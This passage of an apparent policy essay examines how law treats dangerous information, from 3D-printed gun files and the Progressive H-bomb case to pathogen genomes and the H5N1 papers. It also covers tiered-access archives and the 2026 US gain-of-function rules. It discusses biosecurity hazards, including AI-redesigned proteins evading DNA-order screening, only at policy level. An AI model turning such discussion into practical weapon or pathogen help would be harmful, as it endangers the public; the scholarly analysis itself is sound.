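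This is a serious objection, and *Corley* supports it. But the petition overstates the disagreement between courts. Junger wrote his programs to teach people how computers work, which is the kind of evidence Krause asked for, so he might well have won coverage under her test too. The petition also cites a 2022 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., observed that all the other appeals courts to consider the issue agreed that code is speech, but nobody in that case had disputed the point.

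The lawyers' more practical complaint is about timing. A plaintiff must now describe the code's technical nature, users, purpose and message before either side has gathered evidence. For an unfamiliar technology, they argue, this can amount to requiring an expert report at the start. New Jersey can easily reply in this case that the trial judge told the company what to add and it refused. That reply would be less convincing against a hobbyist who couldn't afford an expert.

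Defense Distributed also insists in its petition that the files "do not self-execute". It says that making a gun takes more software, a machine, materials and human judgment, so the files are "mere information stores". But the company's own complaint, as quoted by the Third Circuit, described one class of its files as "ready for insertion into" a 3D printer. The company now says only that some files in this class "can be prepared for manufacturing equipment". Object code doesn't run itself either, since somebody has to start the program. A court has to judge how much the human adds, and choosing the settings for a print job adds very few ideas.

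The most troubling objection concerns the state's motive. According to Defense Distributed, the attorney general named Cody Wilson and his supporters at the law's signing ceremony and warned, "we will come after you". A court that considered the files speech would want to know whether the state was punishing Wilson for his opinions, but a court that finds no speech has no obvious reason to ask. Yet in *Sorrell*, by Krause's own account, the Supreme Court assumed that the data were a mere commodity and still struck down the law because the state wanted to suppress a message it disliked. Hostility to a speaker can apparently matter even when the restricted item isn't speech, and the panel did not discuss whether it mattered in New Jersey.

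New Jersey waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), case 26-184, on 18 September, according to the Supreme Court's docket. The Court requested a response on 24 September, which usually means that at least one justice thinks a petition deserves a closer look. The state obtained an extension and filed its brief in opposition on 25 November. The docket shows no later entry, so the justices have not yet announced whether they will hear the case.

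The justices could take the case without ruling on code. The company first sued in Texas, and a judge there transferred the claims to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit held the transfer unlawful and had the Texas judge ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused three times. The petition's first question is about this dispute, and a ruling on it might only return the case to Texas.

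### California, New York and other countries

California prohibits sharing files that let people print guns at home. In February 2026, its attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued the Gatalog, a group that publishes gun designs, and CTRLPEW, the designer Alex Holladay's business. The state seeks millions of dollars in penalties. Holladay and others sued in Florida, where he publishes, to stop California from applying its rules there. According to Defense Distributed, the Florida judge called the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive" on 27 February and refused temporary relief on the speech claim because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts to apply the five considerations.

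The plaintiffs have since claimed that the files are "digital sculptures" full of art and satire, according to *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), an article in the gun-rights outlet AmmoLand. One design, the "Joshie Woshie 9", mocks Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, for his campaign against homemade guns. The plaintiffs add that the files describe shapes, and that users must run them through separate software and make many choices before they can print anything. Holladay says he has stopped publishing new designs for fear of liability, and another plaintiff says he can't get a reinforced grip to repair his gun.

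The joke gun is a useful test of the function argument. If satire in the design is enough to make a file speech, every publisher can add some, and bans like New Jersey's will soon cover almost nothing. If it isn't enough, a judge has to separate the satire from the parts that fire, and may protect the satire while letting the state ban the gun. The second outcome seems more consistent with Krause's reasoning, but it would give Holladay very little, because people can't download the satire without also downloading the pistol.

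In 2026, New York joined the states with criminal bans by making it a felony to distribute gun files. Several other legislatures have considered requiring printers to block such files.

Governments outside the United States have gone further, mostly without relying on a theory about function. In New South Wales, Australia, unauthorised possession of a digital blueprint for printing or milling a gun carries up to 14 years in prison. Singapore also criminalises unauthorised possession. Canada's 2023 law is narrower. It punishes possessing such files in order to make or traffic guns, and distributing them knowing that someone intends to use them that way. Someone who collects gun files out of curiosity therefore has a defence in Canada but not in New South Wales.

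In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. The offence covers printer files, diagrams and prose, so the law treats a gun file the same way as a bomb recipe. But journalists and researchers depend heavily on the "reasonable excuse" exception for protection.

### A gun file, a viral genome and a written protocol

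American law, by contrast, may treat the same content differently depending on its form and its audience. The table applies the five considerations to three cases: a gun file on a public website, a viral genome that a customer sends to a DNA synthesiser (a machine that assembles DNA to order), and a written protocol for a dangerous experiment. No court has decided any of the three this way, so the last row is a prediction.

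| Consideration | Gun file on a website | Viral genome sent to a synthesiser | Written protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | A digital model that other software turns into machine instructions | Text that a machine converts into a molecule | Ordinary prose |
| Use in practice | Some people study or alter it, others print it | The customer submits it and the machine builds it | A person reads, interprets and adapts it |
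| Who addresses whom | A designer addresses other designers, and indirectly a printer | A person addresses a machine | A person addresses other people |
| Purpose | Mixed | To make DNA | To explain a procedure |
| What it communicates | Shapes and dimensions, sometimes a political point | To the machine, nothing that counts as speech | Methods, and often the reasons for them |
| Likely answer on coverage | Uncertain | Probably not covered | Covered |

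The middle case depends on where the genome goes. The customer's order resembles a programmer's commands to a computer, which *Corley* placed outside the First Amendment, so a government could probably require checks on such orders without raising a free-speech problem. If a virologist deposits the same sequence in GenBank, other scientists read it, compare it with those of related viruses and use it to design tests. A judge would probably find that use expressive, but one who took the chart cases seriously might see the genome as one more technical tool that specialists rely on.

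Krause wrote the test for code, and it is hardly needed for the protocol. Because the protocol is prose, a government ban on it would normally have to pass strict scrutiny.

None of the five considerations concerns how many people could die. A court considers the size of the harm only if it first decides that the First Amendment covers the item and then weighs the government's reasons. If a pistol file is purely functional, New Jersey can imprison someone for sending it without proving that the ban saves anyone. A plain-English recipe for a pandemic virus is more dangerous, but it would start with much more protection, because the state would have to justify stopping it under the hardest test in speech law. The state might succeed, since few purposes are more compelling than preventing a pandemic.

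A defender of the function view can reply that function roughly measures how little work remains before somebody gets hurt. A gun file leaves its user far less to learn than a protocol does, so a law that focuses on functional files focuses on information that unskilled people can use. But function is an incomplete measure of danger, because it reflects the chance of success and not the number of victims.

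It may also become less reliable as laboratories automate. A procedure written as instructions for a laboratory robot would look much more like a gun file than a book, even if the steps were identical to those in a published article. A legislature could then ban the robot's version fairly easily while the article stayed online, but a competent programmer could use the article to write the robot's version, much as a foreign spy could have typed in the code from Junger's textbook.

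## The case from scale of harm: some knowledge could kill too many

A legislature that wanted to treat the article and the robot's version alike could ignore the information's format and ask how many people would die if somebody misused it. Under that test, it would restrict a guide to building a pandemic virus in any format but not a pistol file, because a virus, unlike a bullet, can keep spreading after the attacker stops.

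Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. It uses "data hazard" for the most specific kind of dangerous information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An "idea hazard" is a general concept that is dangerous even without such detail, because a well-trained person may be able to work from it. An "attention hazard" arises because there are countless ways to do harm and an attacker has to search for a good one. Pointing one out saves him that search even if the facts are already public, which is a problem for anyone who defends repeating public facts.

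Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. But he argues that a threat to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even if it is very unlikely and remote. People who would restrict information based on the scale of harm it could cause rely heavily on that claim.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, applied the idea to virology after a team published how it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) accepted that the benefits might have justified the risk. Esvelt objected that experts had debated the danger only after publication, when nobody could take the information back. Just one well-meaning scientist can release such information, he wrote. He doubted that a world in which many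 individuals could each inflict mass harm would last long. He deliberately gave no citations for the already public hazards he mentioned, because each new link makes them easier to find.

He later focused on projects that look for animal viruses capable of causing a pandemic. In 2022 the GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, published his paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*. It starts from the premise that nobody yet knows of a virus that could credibly cause a new pandemic, though some researchers hope to identify one and announce it. Once they did, more than 1,000 people could assemble it from the sequence. A single person with a list of such viruses could start several pandemics at once, and they would spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines.

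If Esvelt is right, the most dangerous item may be one English sentence identifying a virus that would spread among humans. The virus's genetic sequence could already be in a public archive among thousands of harmless ones. The function test from New Jersey gives no basis for restricting that sentence, because it is plainly speech.

### Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm

Volokh's possible exception for nuclear and biological attacks is the best-developed legal version of this view. For ordinary crimes, including murder, he would protect dual-use information even if people died as a result. The United States had more than 17,000 homicides a year when he wrote, and he thought the First Amendment required accepting a few more. His exception would apply only where a single incident could kill tens of thousands of people.

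Above that threshold, Volokh would let the government stop private scientists from publishing even if they had never signed a secrecy agreement. In effect, only people with official permission could work in the restricted fields, and they could share results only with cleared colleagues. He acknowledged that secrecy might slow research on vaccines and detectors so much that the rule would hurt defenders more than attackers. The public would also struggle to debate whether to restrict a piece of laboratory equipment if nobody could explain how a terrorist might use it.

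He still preferred an explicit test of scale to the alternatives. A judge who upheld a ban by classifying dangerous instructions as conduct would create a rule that other judges could apply to far less dangerous speech. He would not extend the exception to people who merely urge others to build such weapons, because he doubted that advocacy much affects whether terrorists or governments want them.

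### Two federal models

American law already has one category of information defined by its subject, and it grew out of a decision by scientists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers that might help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. The most important withheld result was probably a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. This may be the best historical example of keeping a single fact secret and doing some good by it.

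Congress made such secrecy compulsory in 1946 and kept a revised version of the rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The 1954 Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most official secrets, they don't need an official to classify them. The government has applied the rule even to what a private citizen works out alone. The Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe the data will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. A court can also order someone not to publish.

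Mark and Scher propose the Act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research. They expect courts to treat any such scheme as a classic prior restraint, lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The analogy is also incomplete. The nuclear rules worked in large part because governments could control uranium and plutonium as well as the designs.

The other federal model, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), depends on the speaker's state of mind. It covers instructions for making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. It bars distributing them with the intent that they be used for a federal crime of violence, or giving them to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use them that way. Volokh notes that a website operator pleaded guilty under the law in 2002. The law treats a pipe-bomb recipe and a plague recipe the same,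 and it doesn't reach a virologist who publishes for other scientists. Good intentions gave a Wisconsin magazine much less protection under the Atomic Energy Act.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

On 27 February 1979, the political magazine *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy an article and asked it to check the technical facts. "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", by the freelance writer Howard Morland, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, so the government sued, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

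Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, conceded that Morland's article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because it takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the weapon some twenty-six years after the United States first exploded one. The magazine said that everything in the article was available to a diligent reader, but Warren found concepts that he could not find in public sources, and he thought Morland had needed real skill to select and combine the relevant facts.

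He then compared two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". Davis used much the same reasoning about gun files in 2016, though the possible disaster was far smaller.

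The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that the history was years old, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that no specific statute was involved. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

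Warren was uncomfortable about issuing an injunction. He had declined to appoint a panel of expert witnesses because he expected it only to add to the conflicting opinions. At the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, he offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could produce similar cases. The parties did not agree to mediate, and he issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

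The secrecy collapsed within months. Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The court order prevented Knoll from saying whether it was accurate. According to EBSCO, an ACLU investigator found highly technical reports on hydrogen bombs publicly available at the Los Alamos laboratory, and the government then reclassified them and closed the library. In an affidavit preserved in Opinion Archives' *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts who disputed the government's claims said the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of Morland's manuscript.

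The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He heard the arguments in a closed hearing in June and left it in place, explaining why in a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, and another newspaper printed it.

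The government dropped the case after the restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to vLex's *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that the appeals court vacated the injunction, while Volokh cites the appeal as dismissed. Either way, no higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. *The Progressive* published the article that November.

The episode is embarrassing for believers in secrecy and suggests that Warren overestimated the danger, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to compare the two mistakes. Volokh doubts that the article seriously threatened national security, since only advanced countries have the industry to build a hydrogen bomb and their scientists could probably deduce the design. If so, the need for that industry protected the world much more than the injunction did. A small group trying to build a virus would need far less industry,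 so Warren's argument is probably stronger for biology than for the hydrogen bomb.

### Learned Hand's formula

Warren never estimated how likely the annihilation was. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, had said in 1950 that courts should ask whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger. If *P* is the probability that the speech leads to the harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *S* is the burden the restriction imposes, the government may act when *P* × *H* is greater than *S*. Hand had used similar algebra in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour.

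The main opinion in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) adopted his formula, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the overthrow of the government. The opinion did not require that an attempt be imminent or have a strong chance of success, because a revolution would have been so grave. An essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reviewed the leading cases on crimes committed through speech and found that *Dennis* was the only one in which the speech had not clearly caused serious social harm and had no obvious potential to do so.

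In 1957 the Court narrowed the kind of advocacy the government could punish, and *Brandenburg* later replaced Hand's sliding scale with a requirement of imminent and likely lawbreaking. The Court never formally overruled *Dennis*, but few judges now rely on the sliding scale in cases about advocacy. It is still tempting to use it in cases about instructions, because *Brandenburg*'s test fits them badly.

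### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 100,000 people receive a gun file, and 1 in 1,000 of them uses it to kill one person. The expected toll is 100 deaths. Suppose another 100,000 people receive a guide to making a pandemic pathogen, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of using it to kill 10 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, a thousand times as many, even though each recipient of the guide is ten thousand times less likely to kill anyone.

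Everything now depends on the 1 in 10 million. The table changes that number and keeps the rest.

| Chance that a given recipient misuses the guide successfully | Chance that any of the 100,000 does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
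| 1 in 100 billion | About 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The guide and the gun file do equal expected harm when the chance falls to 1 in 10 billion. Below that, the gun file is worse. Even in the first row, there is a 99% chance that the guide kills nobody, while the gun file almost certainly kills about 100 people. Someone who compared the two afterwards would therefore usually conclude that the government had worried about the wrong one.

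We can't learn from experience which row we are in. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. If 100,000 people read the guide and none of them attacked anyone, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000, which would mean 30 million expected deaths. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10 billion, we would need 30 billion harmless readers, several times the number of people alive.

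Anyone who wants a probability must therefore guess how many people would want to cause a pandemic, how many could do the laboratory work, and how often the virus would spread. Errors in these guesses multiply. Esvelt's own figures for how many people have the skills are very far apart, though they don't strictly contradict each other. According to The Federalist's *It's Time to Make Sure Research on Pandemics Isn't Causing Them* (2022), an article in a conservative magazine, he told a Senate hearing that 30,000 people with doctorates in the United States alone could make a pandemic virus once its genome was public. His Geneva paper puts the number at more than 1,000. The number of skilled people who want to kill millions should be even harder to estimate.

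He also told the senators that research to identify such viruses would probably kill a hundred times as many people as it saved. If he has overestimated the chance of misuse by a factor of a hundred, the research would save as many people as it killed. My table, like most arguments of this kind, leaves out the lives saved. In its first row, a 1 in 100 chance that the guide helped prevent an equally deadly natural pandemic would offset the expected deaths.

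In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) ask scientists to judge how much new information would help good actors as well as bad ones. That is clearly the right comparison, though it adds another quantity that nobody can measure.

### Tiny probabilities and abused secrets

Hand's formula can justify almost any censorship if the imagined disaster is large enough. If an official describes a way for a billion people to die, even a 1 in 10 million chance of it means 100 expected deaths, the same as for the gun file, and no critic could prove that the chance is lower. *Dennis* suggests that frightened judges may accept such an argument.

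Volokh considers the probability of harm too hard to estimate to be of practical use, so he would tentatively let the government restrict explanations of how to build nuclear or biological weapons without judges asking how likely anyone is to use them. He limits the exception by subject and by the number of deaths in one incident, and he would restrict only speech that gives a criminal substantial help. So although the exception, unlike the *Dennis* test, doesn't discount the harm by its improbability, an official couldn't use it against a political party by predicting a civil war.

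The category might not stay that narrow. Volokh was unsure about an article on security gaps at nuclear power plants. A 2001 paper on a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus is a harder case because, in his view, publishing it alerted governments to a threat they needed to confront but also made the threat worse.

Officials have also abused secrecy. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that many insiders owe their power to their access to secrets. The EFF notes that the US government has at times treated encryption, socialism and Islam as dangerous. In the *Progressive* case, officials classified letters to two senators, though this had little to do with stopping a foreign bomb programme. Suppression can even help an enemy by signalling that an idea is valuable, as when the government's lawsuit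 revealed that Morland had got something right.

Some scientists object to Esvelt's position for a different reason. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career*, the interviewer doubted that anyone could understand a new virus well enough without animal experiments, even if it belonged to a familiar family. Esvelt accepts part of this. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said it is almost always better to know, and that journals and careers reward scientists for finding out, but he thinks pandemic-capable viruses are among the rare exceptions.

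### Review, insurance and expiry

Independent review would do more to limit abuse than to resolve the unknown probability. Esvelt suggested that experts from several fields, with no conflicts of interest, should confidentially examine plans to assemble viruses that infect mammals before the work begins, when there are no results to censor. They could propose a safer way to get the same benefit, such as using a virus without a deadly relative. Warren's proposed mediators would have been a cruder form of this review, applied to a finished article. He worried that more experts would only produce more disagreement. That problem is less serious if the panel has to reach a decision, but outsiders would still have to trust people whose reasons they could not read.

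*Delay, Detect, Defend* also proposes liability and insurance for catastrophic outcomes. To set premiums, an insurer would have to guess at a probability that courts can't estimate. Its guess might be no better than a judge's, but an insurer that guessed too low would lose money, at least in a disaster small enough for the company to survive.

An expiry date would deal with secrets that outlast their purpose. Restricted Data stay restricted until the government chooses to release them, so officials can keep a secret by doing nothing. A law on pathogen data could reverse this by ending each restriction after a few years unless officials justified it again to independent reviewers. Warren's reasoning supports such a limit, since he accepted that other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually and wanted to suppress the article to gain time. Automatic release would be reckless for a virus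 that still had no vaccine, so the reviewers would need the power to renew restrictions. They could let a restriction lapse once vaccines or reliable detection had made the information much less dangerous.

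## The case for controlled access: from the bird flu papers to Biosecurity Data Levels

Even a temporary restriction shuts out vaccine researchers along with everyone else. Many biologists and security experts would rather give sensitive material to people who can show who they are and why they need it. Medical researchers already use patient records on roughly these terms. This arrangement is usually called tiered access, because riskier material calls for stricter vetting.

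Jassi Pannu, who works on pandemic risks at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made the basic argument for controlled access in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Anyone can now download most pathogen data anonymously, so she thinks even minor barriers would make a difference. She worries mainly about lone attackers and small groups. A government has less reason to want a pandemic weapon, because it would have to vaccinate its own population first, and somebody would probably notice that.

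This argument holds even if vetting doesn't stop everyone. A determined expert might get through by lying about his purpose or using a stolen account, but he would leave a trail, which most people planning mass murder presumably want to avoid. A more basic problem was that, for most of the past twenty years, nobody was ready to do the vetting when a dangerous result came up.

### The 1918 influenza genome

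The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. In October 2005, Jeffery Taubenberger's team at a US military pathology institute published the last part of the virus's genome in *Nature*. That same week, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in *Science* that they had reconstructed the virus.

Shortly before publication, the US health secretary had asked a new advisory committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review the work. The board voted unanimously for publication and wanted the authors to explain the public-health benefits more clearly. Its vote was only advisory, and Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted no, unless the government had classified it.

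The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy called the decision "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times*. They thought the exact genome should have gone only to scientists who could offer suitable security assurances. This was a form of tiered access, but they didn't explain who would check the assurances.

The danger has probably fallen since 2005. In 2010, Rafael Medina and colleagues found that the vaccine against the 2009 pandemic flu protected mice from the 1918 virus. The board could not have counted on that when it met in 2005, so the lower danger is due more to luck than to the board's judgment.

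### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. That year Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted one to *Nature*. Each paper described an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

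In December 2011 the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never advised redaction before. The editors held the papers back but wanted a way to send the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them, and the US government agreed to look for one.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, mostly flu experts, to Geneva in February 2012. They concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would serve public health better than quickly publishing redacted ones. Redaction would have required someone to hold the missing details, decide who could have them and deal with any recipient who passed them on. No organisation was doing this, and the group did not think anyone could set one up quickly.

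US law also made it harder for officials to share the papers with a few hundred responsible people than with the whole world. Export rules exempt research that anyone can read, but they might apply to a paper sent privately to selected foreigners. Freedom-of-information law might also force an agency to give its copy to anyone who asked.

The NSABB met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. Its members voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. They had heard new evidence about the risks and about how the findings might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and had learned that limited sharing was not feasible. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a letter that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result. Both papers appeared within three months.

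In the vote that led to the reversal, the members were choosing between full publication and something close to suppression, and a third of them still voted against Fouchier's paper. We don't know how they would have voted if a secure archive with a competent gatekeeper had existed. The reversal therefore doesn't prove that the fears were exaggerated, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

### The Dutch export licence

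Fouchier also faced export controls in the Netherlands. European Union rules require a licence to export technology related to certain dangerous organisms, and the Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, was an export. Fouchier first said he would send it without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it in April 2012.

Erasmus received its licence to publish but sued anyway, to establish that it had never needed one. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied, because the work had a practical aim and its results were new, even though its methods were known. An appeals court annulled the judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, because Erasmus already had its licence and so no longer had a reason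 to sue. Europe therefore still has no clear answer on whether virologists need a licence to publish. The Dutch legal theory resembles the one the State Department used against Defense Distributed, and it too lets officials only approve or refuse publication.

### The missing toxin sequence

In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported finding what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. No known antitoxin seemed to work against it. After consulting federal agencies, they published their findings in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the genetic sequence, which they planned to withhold until a treatment existed.

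The editors could accept this partly because few people urgently needed the sequence. Botulism doesn't spread from person to person, so health officials wouldn't need it to track an epidemic. But other laboratories complained that they couldn't get the material to check the claim. CDC scientists eventually tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the secrecy was unnecessary and may have delayed this finding. The sequence has since become public.

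### Horsepox, and whichever journal says yes

The horsepox paper that alarmed Esvelt appeared in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. David Evans's team at the University of Alberta had worked with a company that wanted a new smallpox vaccine. Two other journals had turned the paper down, though not necessarily over safety. *PLOS ONE*'s dual-use research committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

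The committee may have been right, but its decision bound everyone. If ten careful journals would reject a paper and an eleventh accepts it, the paper still becomes public. Leaving the choice to editors therefore tends to let the least worried one decide.

### A working archive, in 2025

Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues tried controlled access, the arrangement that had been missing in 2012. They reported in *Science* in October 2025 that the software DNA companies use to check orders could miss some proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They had worked with the companies to improve the software before publishing. Other people who build such checks needed the data, but someone trying to evade the checks could also use it.

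The authors gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by risk. Applicants give their name, institution and purpose, experts review the request, and those approved sign an agreement on how they will use the files. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for this over the long term. Under the arrangement, restrictions can be lowered when the risk falls, and a new custodian can be found if IBBIS closes.

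*Science* agreed to publish on these terms, which settles most of the practical questions that the Geneva meeting could not resolve. But this was an easy case. The authors volunteered, a rich company paid, and most readers could follow the argument without seeing the restricted files. A virologist whose career depends on a dataset, or whose government wants to keep it from a rival, may be much less cooperative.

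### What American rules control

Federal law controls dangerous biological material more tightly than information about it. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it can hold, use or transfer any organism or toxin on an official list, and its staff must pass a security check. Export rules cover many of the same organisms and some related technology, but they generally exempt information that scientists have published or intend to publish. The Commerce Department excludes ready-to-print gun files from that exemption, but not pathogen data. A virologist therefore needs permission to send a colleague a vial of a listed virus, but usually not to post its genome.

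The government also influences experiments because it funds so many of them. After the H5N1 dispute, it issued a series of policies on dual-use research, the last in May 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", which the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* summarised as altering a pathogen or toxin in ways that could have significant consequences for society.

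In its *Implementation Update*, NIH quickly withdrew its own version of the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research. In June it announced that it would end funding for projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was in place. The order had set a 120-day deadline for that policy, but it took more than fourteen months.

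The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. A new independent body must review work that merely might lead to one of these outcomes before it can be funded. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the rules and noted that they prohibit both the H5N1 experiments and the resurrection of the 1918 virus.

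The policy is much gentler on publication. It says journals "should consider" setting up special reviews for risky papers, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. The stronger controls are in the funding terms. A scientist doing borderline work needs a risk plan, which may include limits on sharing information, and the funding agency can make the plan a condition of the grant. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Courts usually give a government more freedom to set terms for research it pays for than to ban publication, so funding terms may be the easiest legal way to restrict pathogen data. The policy also uses Bostrom's term "information hazard" for one of the harms that can make research too dangerous.

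The policy leaves two large gaps. Private laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, though officials will explore further rules. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so designs for new organisms are otherwise unrestricted until someone proposes to make one.

Scientists disagree about the new US rules on risky pathogen research. The American Society for Microbiology said the definitions are so broad that they will impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter regulation find the wording vague. Part of the reason is that the government has moved from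 a list of named organisms to a judgment about risk that could apply to any organism, a change described in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Although a list misses new threats, it lets scientists check whether the virus they study is covered.

The timetable is also unclear. One passage gives the agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's notice about the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), confirms that research NIH has already paused will stay paused until NIH sets its requirements.

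### Biosecurity Data Levels

None of these rules sorts data by how dangerous it is. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) proposed doing that in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February. They worry that an AI model trained on the right data could learn to predict or design more dangerous viruses. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) traced the idea to a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

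Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but the abstract in *Science* says those researchers had backed an earlier plea to keep AI from helping people make bioweapons. Four of the paper's twelve authors had also joined that plea. It called for data controls, but signing it didn't mean approving the framework's five levels.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), gives the details. The name "Biosecurity Data Levels" (BDLs) deliberately recalls laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, so a dataset from a level-3 laboratory isn't automatically BDL-3.

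| Level | What data it holds | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Users of a managed service | Logs, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of the intended use |
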